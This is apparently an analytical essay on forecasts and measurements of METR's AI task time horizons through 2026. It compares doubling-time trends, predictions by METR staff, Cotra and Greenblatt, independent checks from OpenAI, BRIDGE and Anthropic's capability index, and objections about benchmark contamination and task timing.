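### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

In late 2025, before METR had published a horizon for Opus 4.5, a member of its staff informally asked colleagues how long the longest horizon would be by the end of 2026. Twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68% that it would exceed 16 hours, and ten gave an average of 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. The answers assumed that METR would still be reporting a comparable measure, which the staff thought only about 60% likely.

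These probabilities imply a median of a little over 20 hours. The record at the time was 2.7 hours, set by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Starting from that record, the seven-month trend would reach 10 hours by the end of 2026, and the four-month trend would reach 27. The median corresponds to a doubling time of about four and a half months, so the forecast by METR's staff was much closer to the four-month trend. One reader objected that 20 hours would be far above trend. Astra has since reached about twice that, which the staff had given less than a one-in-three chance.

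Ajeya Cotra published a more detailed forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 14 January 2026. Her median for the longest 50% horizon METR would have reported by 31 December was 24 hours, and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, but probably around 40 hours in reality. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon accurately, and she did not try to account for how those tasks might change the result.

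Cotra started from the long-run trend and raised her median because the recent pace might be faster. Starting from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes, her three figures correspond to these doubling times:

| | Horizon at end of 2026 | Doubling time from Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 15 hours | 8.1 months |
| Seven-month trend | 18 hours | 7 months |
| Median | 24 hours | 5.7 months |
| 80th percentile | about 40 hours | 4.3 months |
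| Four-month trend | 47 hours | 4 months |

Her median pace was almost the same as Greenblatt's 170 days. The seven-month trend fell well inside her range, and the four-month trend fell just outside it. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her forecast implied about a one-in-eight chance of growth at the four-month rate or faster.

She withdrew the forecast on 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Her median forecast implied a horizon of about 6.5 hours for a model released in early February, but METR had estimated roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, and gave more weight to the number of long tasks Opus 4.6 had solved and to projects outside the suite. In those projects, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game, work that would take people weeks or months. With ten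 months of progress left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of it. Her new guess for the year-end horizon was more than 100 hours.

With Astra at 40 hours, her January forecast looks more accurate than her March revision. The result is 0.7 doublings above her January median, at her 80th percentile, and at least 1.3 doublings below her March guess. On the same bell curve, the January forecast gave a horizon above 100 hours only about a 1% chance, so the March revision was a very large change to make after one noisy measurement. METR's two higher readings for GPT-5.6 Sol would make the March guess look better, but METR did not consider them robust.

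### Predicting a horizon from other benchmarks

A forum post from February 2026 set out to estimate the horizons of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex before METR published them, without using a doubling time. The author started with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability, and added four newer benchmarks. The author then fitted a line relating the combined score to the logarithm of METR's horizon for eight models from 2025.

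The author's social media followers expected, on average, 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 7.9 hours for Opus 4.6. The fit gave a similar estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex but a far higher one for Opus 4.6. The author did not trust the gap, because much of the Opus 4.6 estimate came from one very high score, on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and developers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their models do best. The author therefore guessed 8.7 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.25 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex.

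METR estimated time horizons of 12.0 hours for Opus 4.6, after the March correction, and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, before the correction. The guesses were 0.5 doublings too low for Opus 4.6 and 0.3 doublings too high for GPT-5.3-Codex. The unadjusted fit had at least correctly predicted that Opus 4.6 would have a much longer horizon than GPT-5.3-Codex.

On 20 February the author refitted the model with scores from Google's new Gemini 3.1 Pro. These made ARC-AGI-2 look easier and SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, look harder. The refit put GPT-5.3-Codex slightly ahead of Opus 4.6, which made the ranking worse. It also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro an estimate of 11 hours, which the author planned to discount because the previous Gemini's result had been 18.5% below its fitted value. The post's headline guesses had no ranges, though they needed wide ones, since adding one model's scores could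 reverse the order of two others.

### Which way the forecasts missed

The table lists the forecasts in order. A positive error again means that the models did better than predicted.

| Forecast | Made | Doubling time | Predicted | Measured | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 curve, 80% horizon at end of 2025 | April 2025 | shrinking | 4 hours | 32 minutes | −2.9 |
| Greenblatt, GPT-5 | July 2025 | about 4 months | 2.75 hours | 2.3 hours | −0.3 |
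| Greenblatt, path to 2028, read off at September 2026 | August 2025 | 5.6 months | 11 hours | about 40 hours | +1.8 |
| METR staff, end of 2026 | late 2025 | 4.5 months | just over 20 hours | about 40 hours so far | +0.9 |
| Cotra, end of 2026 | January 2026 | 5.7 months | 24 hours | about 40 hours so far | +0.7 |
| Forum post, Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | none | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours | +0.5 |
| Forum post, GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | none | 8.25 hours | 6.5 hours | −0.3 |
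| Cotra, revised, end of 2026 | March 2026 | at most 3 months | over 100 hours | about 40 hours so far | −1.3 or lower |

Forecasters seem to have given too much weight to the latest results. The first reasoning models made very fast growth look likely in early 2025. Those who expected it were disappointed that year, and they lowered their forecasts just before strong models came out the following winter. Cotra's scores for her December 2024 predictions fit this pattern. She had overestimated nearly all the benchmark results she forecast for the end of 2025. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI announced a jump from about 2% to 24% a week after she registered her forecast.

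Longer-range forecasts swung in the same way. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15% in August 2025, then raised it to just under 30% in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026). The AI Futures Project moved its date for automated coding from 2027 to May 2031 in its December 2025 model, according to 一色's article for a Japanese trade outlet, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). A few months later the group wrote that agentic coding had advanced faster than it expected. It shortened its timelines again in November 2026, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post on Zvi's blog. Zvi thinks the change is in the right direction but worries that some people are now overreacting and that many are making updates they should have made months earlier.

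Forecasters who hedged towards the slower trend would have been more accurate for 2026 if they had used the faster one. But several errors in the table depend on Astra's score. If its true horizon were 20 hours, Cotra's January median would be 0.3 doublings too high instead of 0.7 too low, and the METR staff's median would be about right. Mythos Preview provides some support for the faster trend that doesn't depend on Astra, since its horizon of at least 16 hours in April was about twice what Cotra's median pace implied for that date.

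### Forecasts still open

Both of Cotra's forecasts resolve on 31 December 2026. The result for the January forecast can only rise before then, unless METR revises Astra's score or rejects the comparison with the older suite. For the March forecast, the record must pass 100 hours, which would take another 1.3 doublings. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, that would happen in late January 2027, a few weeks after the deadline.

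Greenblatt's 2026 post contains a far bolder forecast for the same date. He expected 50% horizons of years to decades, but 90% horizons of only hours or days, on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's suite covers a broader mix of tasks, so its overall horizon cannot show whether this forecast was right.

*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post on METR's January re-measurement, predicted that growth in task horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The post estimated that horizons were then growing tenfold a year. METR's November figure is the same, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, but the forecast allows for a slowdown as late as 2027.

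In his August 2025 post, Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that models would reach an 80% horizon of one month by the start of 2028. He calculated that this would require an average doubling time of 96days, about twice as fast as the historical pace. Starting from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours, the required doubling time is now about 118 days. The four-month trend would bring the 80% horizon to about 147 hours by the start of 2028, just short of METR's 167-hour working month.

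## Whether other measurements show the same pace

Most measurements on other tasks give a doubling time between four and six months. They indicate that horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend, but they support the four-month figure less clearly. The measurements most independent of METR are also the least precise.

Every score so far relies on METR's tasks and human times, so an error in either could affect all of them. Another measurement can reveal such an error only if its tasks, human times or method come from somewhere else.

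### Nine benchmarks from different fields

METR's July 2025 comparison used nine existing benchmarks and no new experiments. METR chose benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people and for which many leading models had public scores. It then fitted its usual logistic curve and, for each benchmark, kept only the models that had set a record.

The median doubling time was about four months, but the pace varied widely. Horizons doubled every two to six months on software, science questions and contest mathematics, and about every three months on practice papers for the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

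METR's suite still influenced several of these results. A score gives a horizon only if one knows how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and for some benchmarks METR had just one overall percentage per model. In those cases it assumed the average slope from its own suite, where the log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 with each doubling of task length. On a benchmark whose tasks are all about the same length, this gives

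growth in doublings = rise in log-odds of success ÷ slope

If the tasks all take an hour and the best score rises from 30% to 70% in a year, the log-odds of success rise by 1.69. At an assumed slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, that is 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. At a slope of 1.0, the same scores give one doubling every seven months. METR was able to check the assumed slope on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with separate scores for easy, medium and hard problems. The true slope there was much steeper than 0.6, so the assumption made growth look too fast.

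Many of the human times are also estimates. For the AIME papers, a METR researcher who had taken the contest in high school divided the three-hour limit among the problems, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where AI is about to improve, which would leave fields where AI improves slowly out of the comparison.

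In some fields a time horizon means very little. On Video-MME, a test of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline to 50% gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, mostly because longer videos are not much harder. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison, so the four-month median covers only tasks that get harder for AI as they take people longer.

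The comparison makes it unlikely that the fast growth of 2024 and early 2025 was specific to METR's tasks, but it does not test the four-month figure on later models. Nearly all its data come from models released before METR stated that figure.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has estimated time horizons for cybersecurity tasks only. It first put the doubling time at eight months, slower than either trend, and later revised it to 4.7 months. Later models have outperformed projections from both estimates. METR's suite also contains some cybersecurity tasks, but the institute is a separate organisation, and it too shortened its estimate of the doubling time.

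### Human times inferred from model results

Timing people is the most expensive part of METR's method. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to avoid most of it by estimating a task's difficulty from which models can do it. They used item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ, and each task has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones:

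p(success) = σ( a × (θ − b) )

Fitting this to the models' successes and failures puts all the tasks on one scale of difficulty. To convert difficulty into human time, Liu and colleagues used METR's 170 original tasks, whose human times they knew. On those tasks, difficulty is roughly linear in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each one-point increase in difficulty multiplies the time by 2.26. They could then estimate the human time for any other task on the scale, including those in SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) and GDPval (office work from 44 occupations).

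Liu and colleagues took the most capable model from each two-month period, converted its ability to a task length, and found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months. The 80% horizon doubled at a similar pace. They plot a 95% interval but do not state its limits. Doubling every six months is two doublings a year, which is closer to the seven-month trend (1.7) than to the four-month trend (3).

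The BRIDGE figure is also close to METR's long-run estimate at the time, 196 days, or 6.4 months. Each is a single rate for a whole series, so it would blend any speed-up since 2024 with the slower years before it. The newest models in the BRIDGE study date from late 2025, before the strong results of the following winter.

BRIDGE's agreement with METR is weaker confirmation than it seems. The factor of 2.26 comes entirely from METR's human times. If METR overestimated how long its longest tasks take humans, the factor is too high, and BRIDGE exaggerates growth for the same reason METR does. BRIDGE also uses METR's results as part of the data for estimating each model's ability.

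Two checks compared predicted times with human times from other sources. On Cybench, a set of hacking contests, 92% of the predicted times were within a factor of two of the first human team's time. For SWE-bench Verified, predicted times increased with the time categories that human reviewers assigned. These checks support the conversion for tasks that take minutes to hours, although the Cybench predictions explained less than half of the variation between tasks (R² = 0.45).

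BRIDGE's and METR's estimates differ more in the length of the horizon than in how fast it grows. BRIDGE estimates a horizon of about two hours for the best model of late 2025, while METR measured almost five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Liu and colleagues also rank Claude Opus 4.5 above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The wider mix of work may explain part of the difference between the two estimates.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

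OpenAI's figures come from requests that its own researchers made to coding agents in the course of their work, and do not use METR's tasks or timings. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier examined each session, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI excluded sessions with an unclear outcome.

That report came out in September. The November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for two task lengths in March and October 2026. OpenAI does not convert them into horizons, but the two lengths are enough to fit a rough logistic curve. The calculation below places each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

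| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Fall in log-odds per doubling of length | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Over those seven months, the 50% horizon would double once on the slower trend and 1.75 times on the faster one. The estimate of 1.4 doublings is almost exactly halfway between the two.

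Small changes in the data could move the estimated doubling time above seven months or below four. If agents had succeeded on 43% of the shorter tasks in October instead of 46%, the estimate would be 7.7 months. If the curve's slope had stayed constant at the average of its two values, and the curve had only shifted towards longer tasks, the estimate would be 3.5 months.

A change in the mix of work could easily produce an error of three percentage points. In OpenAI's breakdown by kind of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. If requests were split equally between those two tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%. If 60% of requests were for monitoring, it would be 57%, even though the agents were no better at either task.

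OpenAI itself warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. In September OpenAI reported that the use of agents for monitoring and technical help had grown especially fast between January and August. Agents do best at those two kinds of work, so the shift may have made progress look faster than it was. But researchers also began to delegate more ambitious tasks, which would make progress look slower.

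Another difference is that models work alone in METR's tests. In the September data, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI describes the November successes as tasks that agents completed on their own.

### Naam's case that real work lags behind

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues from the same data that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's horizons were about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as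 high as his.

Those benchmark figures are projections. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about 4 hours is closer to a direct measurement, and is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Part of the gap comes from how each side counts human time. METR times skilled people who are new to the task. Naam notes that a specialist who knows the code might finish up to ten times faster, so a task that METR counts as ten hours might count as one hour inside a laboratory. This difference alone could account for most of a 15-fold gap, but less than a third of a 33-fold gap.

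Failures unrelated to ability also lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible or runs into a broken tool, the agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. At October's slope of 0.46, this cuts the measured 80% horizon by almost two-thirds, but the 50% horizon by only about 30%. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but the size of the adjustment depends on how many requests he assumes were bound to fail.

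Even after these allowances, his evidence that horizons are much shorter on real research work is strong. The gap appears at two companies and also at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, whereas GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours.

Shorter horizons on real tasks do not by themselves imply slower growth. If horizons on real tasks were always one-fifteenth as long as on METR's, both would double at the same rate, but models would reach each length later on real tasks. With a doubling every four months, the delay would be about 16 months.

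Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart implied, and that the gap is therefore widening. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't be used to test this. OpenAI's data do suggest slower growth at 80%, since the rough calculation above gives a doubling time of 19 months between March and October.

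The same calculation gives a doubling time of five months at 50% success, so the growth claim depends on the threshold. It also depends on extrapolation, because both published success rates for October are below 50% and come from tasks of at least two hours, while the fitted curve reaches 80% at a quarter of an hour. Success rates on shorter tasks would allow a better estimate, but four months is still a short period for comparing growth rates. From June to October, the slower trend predicts 0.6 doublings and the faster trend predicts one.

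METR's own 80% horizon stalled in 2025 as the success curve became flatter, then jumped with Mythos Preview. The slope in OpenAI's data flattened similarly between March and October. Naam's figures therefore show that AI had not become reliable on real research work by October, but they are much weaker evidence that progress will stay slow.

### Anthropic's benchmark index

METR's largest study of a single developer, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured progress without using time horizons. Its main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, interviewing employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

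The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

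The interval understates how much the answer depends on METR's choices. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the report, other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. An analysis that included every developer's models gave 1.4 times. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leaders. The 1.4 figure is more relevant to the seven-month and four-month trends, which describe the best models from any developer.

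The result also depends on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 times, and including these models raised it to 1.9. Using them avoids the delay between training and release, but outsiders cannot test them. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the report, including its highly uncertain guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

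A speed-up in an index cannot show whether task horizons doubled every seven months or every four, because it compares the pace in two periods without giving the starting rate. If horizons and index scores rise in fixed proportion, a speed-up of 1.9 would shorten a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months and a four-month one to 2.1. The all-developer speed-up of 1.4 would shorten them to 5.0 and 2.9 months. METR's latest horizon estimate of 3.6 months falls between these two results, so it could fit either starting rate if the proportion is only approximate.

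METR's fits suggest that horizons were already doubling every three to four months before October 2025. If so, a 1.9-fold speed-up in the index's growth across the industry should have cut the doubling time to about two months, but no measured horizon trend is that fast. Either the speed-up happened mostly at Anthropic, or the relationship between index points and horizons is not fixed.

One conversion from April 2026 shows how badly the second assumption can fail. The LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* converted the rise in index score from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings, which took the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is consistent with that, but GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, has a horizon of about 40 hours. Unless Mythos Preview was far ahead of Astra, the converted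 figure was more than twice the true one.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026), METR acknowledges that the index may also exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it was.

A similar index at OpenAI has risen more steadily. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's internal version grew by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch's own estimate since late 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. Both are close to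 the faster trend, but the rule comes from models whose horizons METR measured, so the match is only partly independent of METR's data.

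## What a match with later models can and cannot show

METR's measurements fit a four-month doubling time better than a seven-month one, but each measurement is so uncertain that the evidence is weaker than it looks in the score tables. Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is the clearest result with a published interval, but it is only about seven times as probable under the four-month trend as under the seven-month one. A five-month doubling time fits nearly as well as a four-month one, and so do several more complicated accounts of growth since 2023.

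### How slowly the two trends separate

The gap between the two trends' predictions grows by 0.107 doublings a month, so one prediction becomes twice the other after a little over nine months. Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the gap was about one doubling, but METR's TH1 interval for Opus 4.5, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, spans 3.5 doublings.

In METR's January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, one of the original paper's main authors admits having no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Measured in doublings, the midpoint between the two trends' predictions is 3.3 hours. A true horizon of 3.5 hours would therefore fit both trends almost equally well, while 6.5 hours would clearly favour the four-month trend.

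A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one trend. It is the probability of the result if one trend is true, divided by its probability if the other is. If measurement errors follow a bell curve in doublings, with standard deviation s, then

likelihood ratio (four months over seven) = exp[ (e₇² − e₄²) ÷ 2s² ]

where e₇ and e₄ are the model's errors against the two trends. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so for Opus 4.5, s is 3.53/3.92 = 0.90 doublings. Its errors are 1.01 and 0.05, which gives exp(0.63), or 1.9. The table repeats this for two other models, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the anchor.

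| Model | Width of interval (doublings) | s | Errors (7 / 4 months) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (TH1) | 2.3 | 0.60 | +0.29 / −0.64 | 1.6 to 1 for seven months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (TH1) | 3.5 | 0.90 | +1.01 / +0.05 | 1.9 to 1 for four months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (TH1.1) | 3.6 | 0.93 | +1.96 / +0.75 | 6.7 to 1 for four months |

The two results from November 2025 barely help distinguish between the two trends. Opus 4.6's result is useful but modest evidence. It would lead a forecaster who had thought the seven-month trend four times as likely as the four-month trend to favour the four-month trend by 1.7 to 1.

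The ratios also depend on the shape of the error curve. Opus 4.6's interval extends 2.5 doublings above the estimate but only 1.2 below it, and both trends' predictions are below the estimate. Calculating s from only the lower half of the interval raises the ratio from 7 to more than 90. That figure depends on how often errors exceed three standard deviations, and a bell curve is least reliable for errors that large.

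A single task can matter as much as the shape of the curve. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have put Opus 4.6's time horizon at 8 or 20 hours instead of the 14.5 hours that METR first reported. With the same s, an estimate of 8 hours would favour the four-month trend by 3 to 1, and 20 hours would favour it by 19 to 1.

Changing the task suite has a similar effect. On TH1.1, Opus 4.5's estimated horizon is just 11% longer, but its interval is only 2.1 doublings wide and its ratio rises from 1.9 to about 9. METR estimated the lengths of most of the added long tasks, and the calculation treats those estimates as exact.

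The same formula shows how long a forecaster would have to wait for a convincing result. If a model is exactly on one of the trends, a ratio of 20 to 1 requires the two predictions to be 2.4 standard deviations apart. METR's intervals have usually spanned a factor of two in each direction, which makes s about 0.5 and the wait just under a year. With s at 0.9, as for the strongest models, the wait is almost 21 months and, counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ends in November 2026.

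### Errors the models share

The three errors are not independent, so the three ratios in the table can't be combined by multiplying them, which would give about 8 to 1 in favor of the four-month trend.

All three scores start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated horizon, so an error in that estimate shifts them all together. The model's TH1.1 interval runs from 32 to 106 minutes, which implies a standard deviation of 0.44 doublings. If its true horizon was one standard deviation below METR's estimate, every later model's error rises by 0.44 doublings, and the product of the ratios becomes almost 80 to 1 in favor of the four-month trend. If it was one standard deviation above, the product becomes 1.2 to 1 in favor of the seven-month trend.

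The anchor may be too low. Shashwat Goel's *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours but on none of the six lasting two to four hours. Those six were mostly cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspects that Anthropic avoided training on cybersecurity because of its potential for misuse. The six failures pulled the logistic curve down and put the horizon at 59 minutes. If later models gained a skill that Anthropic had held back, part of their lead over the anchor is a one-time gain.

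Testing models on the same tasks has the opposite effect, because the error that comes from the tasks cancels when one model's horizon is divided by another's. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. They did not publish the correlation between the errors in two models' horizons, which a proper calculation needs.

The Opus 4.6 ratio depends on how strongly its error is correlated with that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the errors were unrelated, counting both would lower the ratio from 6.7 to just under 5. Assuming a correlation of 0.7 instead would shrink the uncertainty in the comparison to 0.7 doublings and raise the ratio to about 30. Anyone with METR's task-level data could replace this assumption with an estimate by repeatedly resampling the tasks, using the same sample for both models, and recording the ratio of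 their horizons each time.

Mistakes in the human timings cancel in the same way only if they are equally large at every task length. According to METR's January note, Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, pointed out that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Testing more strong models on the same tasks would not reveal this error, because the error would affect all their results in the same direction.

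### Other growth patterns that fit

Rejecting the seven-month trend does not establish the four-month one. If the three results in the table were independent, the best-fitting doubling time would be 4.2 months, with a 95% range from 3.0 to 6.8. Even on this generous assumption, the results are less than 1.5 times as likely under a four-month doubling time as under a five-month one.

A doubling time may not have been constant either. Four patterns are worth comparing, each with illustrative numbers:

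- **A steady rate.** Horizons have doubled every five months since 2023, and the faster and slower stretches are noise.
- **A single break in 2024.** Horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since, the rates given in *METR Time Horizons*.
- **A second speed-up.** Horizons grew threefold a year before 2024, then doubled every four months, then grew 1.4 times as fast from October 2025. The 1.4 is the speed-up METR found in its benchmark index when it included every developer.
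- **Faster than exponential growth.** Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first, in 2023, takes 202 days, chosen so that the total growth up to September 2026 comes out right.

The table gives the number of doublings each pattern predicts between GPT-4 (measured horizon 3.5 minutes), GPT-4o (about 5.5 minutes), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour), Opus 4.5 (5 hours) and GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours). The last column extends each pattern one year past Astra.

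| | March 2023 – May 2024 | May 2024 – February 2025 | February – November 2025 | November 2025 – September 2026 | Horizon in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.7 | 3.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 | |
| Steady five months | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 210 hours |
| Single break in 2024 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 400 hours |
| Second speed-up | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 730 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3,300 hours |

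All four patterns predict too much growth before GPT-4o and too little just after it. A sharper break in the middle of 2024, instead of at its start, would fit these two periods better. But most of the jump after GPT-4o, the clearest break in the series, lies on the flat stretch that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where the scale is least suited to showing a break.

The two later periods are more reliable on that count, but they barely help distinguish between the patterns. A steady five-month doubling time fits worst, falling 1.1 doublings short of the measurements in the final period. The other three patterns are within half a doubling of the measurements in both periods, which is less than the uncertainty in any of the strongest models' horizons. The Indian Express reports a 1.9-fold speed-up for Anthropic alone. Applying that to the pace between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5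 would predict a horizon of almost 120 hours for Astra.

The patterns differ much more in their predictions of future growth. A steady rate and a single break would both leave the doubling time unchanged, but the reinforcement-learning explanation for the single break also predicts a later slowdown. If the horizon returned to tripling each year now, it would be about 120 hours in September 2027 instead of 400.

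If growth in task horizons sped up a second time, the doubling time should stay shorter after October 2025 than it was before. Zvi grants that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview was also a defensible reading of the public models. The two would look the same until horizons either kept growing at the new pace or returned to the old one.

When growth is faster than exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking. With the numbers above, it shrinks so fast that the horizon becomes infinite by September 2028. An infinite horizon can make sense, because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have one. In its January note, METR accepts this as a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, but adds that there is little data on how quickly this will happen. The difference would be hard to see at first. If the next doubling took four months and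 each later one took 10% less time than the one before, there would be 3.4 doublings in the first year, compared with 3 at a constant rate, and 8.7 after two years, compared with 6.

METR still defends the plain exponential with its original comparison of curves. That comparison used only models up to March 2025, so it cannot show which curve later models follow.

### Objections to the tasks and the human timings

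#### Training towards the test

Goel's main objection is that developers could raise their models' horizons without making the models much better at anything else. The paper describing the HCAST collection lists the topic of every task, and many of the tasks in the decisive range of one to four hours are security contests or machine-learning exercises. A developer could write practice problems on the same topics or buy them from a data supplier. Developers have commercial reasons to train for these skills, and OpenAI has openly done so for its Codex models. Goel does not accuse anyone of doing this to look good on METR's chart.

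METR (2026) has evidence on a narrower version of this problem, whether models have seen the tasks themselves. METR has published the problems and solutions for 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1 and for all five RE-Bench tasks. Leaving out these public tasks changes most models' horizons by no more than 5–10%. The exception is Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, success rates rose from between 0% and 50% for Opus 4.5 to between 86% and 100% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 really is strong at optimisation problems, which make up most of RE-Bench. Whatever the cause, a horizon of 7 hours 11 minutes is almost exactly on the four-month trend and lowers the likelihood ratio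 from 6.7 to 2.4.

This check does not answer Goel's objection, because developers can train on a task's topic without seeing the task itself. If they trained this way, the four-month rate would still be correct for METR's task suite but would overstate progress on work they had not trained for. Progress on other benchmarks has a similar pace, which makes a problem specific to METR's tasks less likely, though developers train for many of those benchmarks too.

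Goel also argued that METR's logistic curve produces the exponential trend almost automatically, but this argument did not hold up well in the discussion. A METR employee replaced the curve with a deliberately crude straight-line fit and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed this to METR's tasks being spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of length while models' raw scores rise at a roughly constant rate. Another commenter, who had estimated horizons without assuming a particular curve, got wider intervals but a similar trend. Goel moved towards thinking the choice of curve does not matter, but kept the objection about topics.

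Another commenter saw the same explanation as a reason for caution. By their figures, o3 scored 66% across the suite, GPT-5 scored 70% and Opus 4.5 scored 75%. Converting the scores to human time turns the nine-point gap between o3 and Opus 4.5 into a horizon three times as long. The horizon is a legitimate way to express the scores, but it describes the length of the tasks a model can do, and a model with three times the horizon need not be three times as capable in any other sense.

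#### Who timed the tasks

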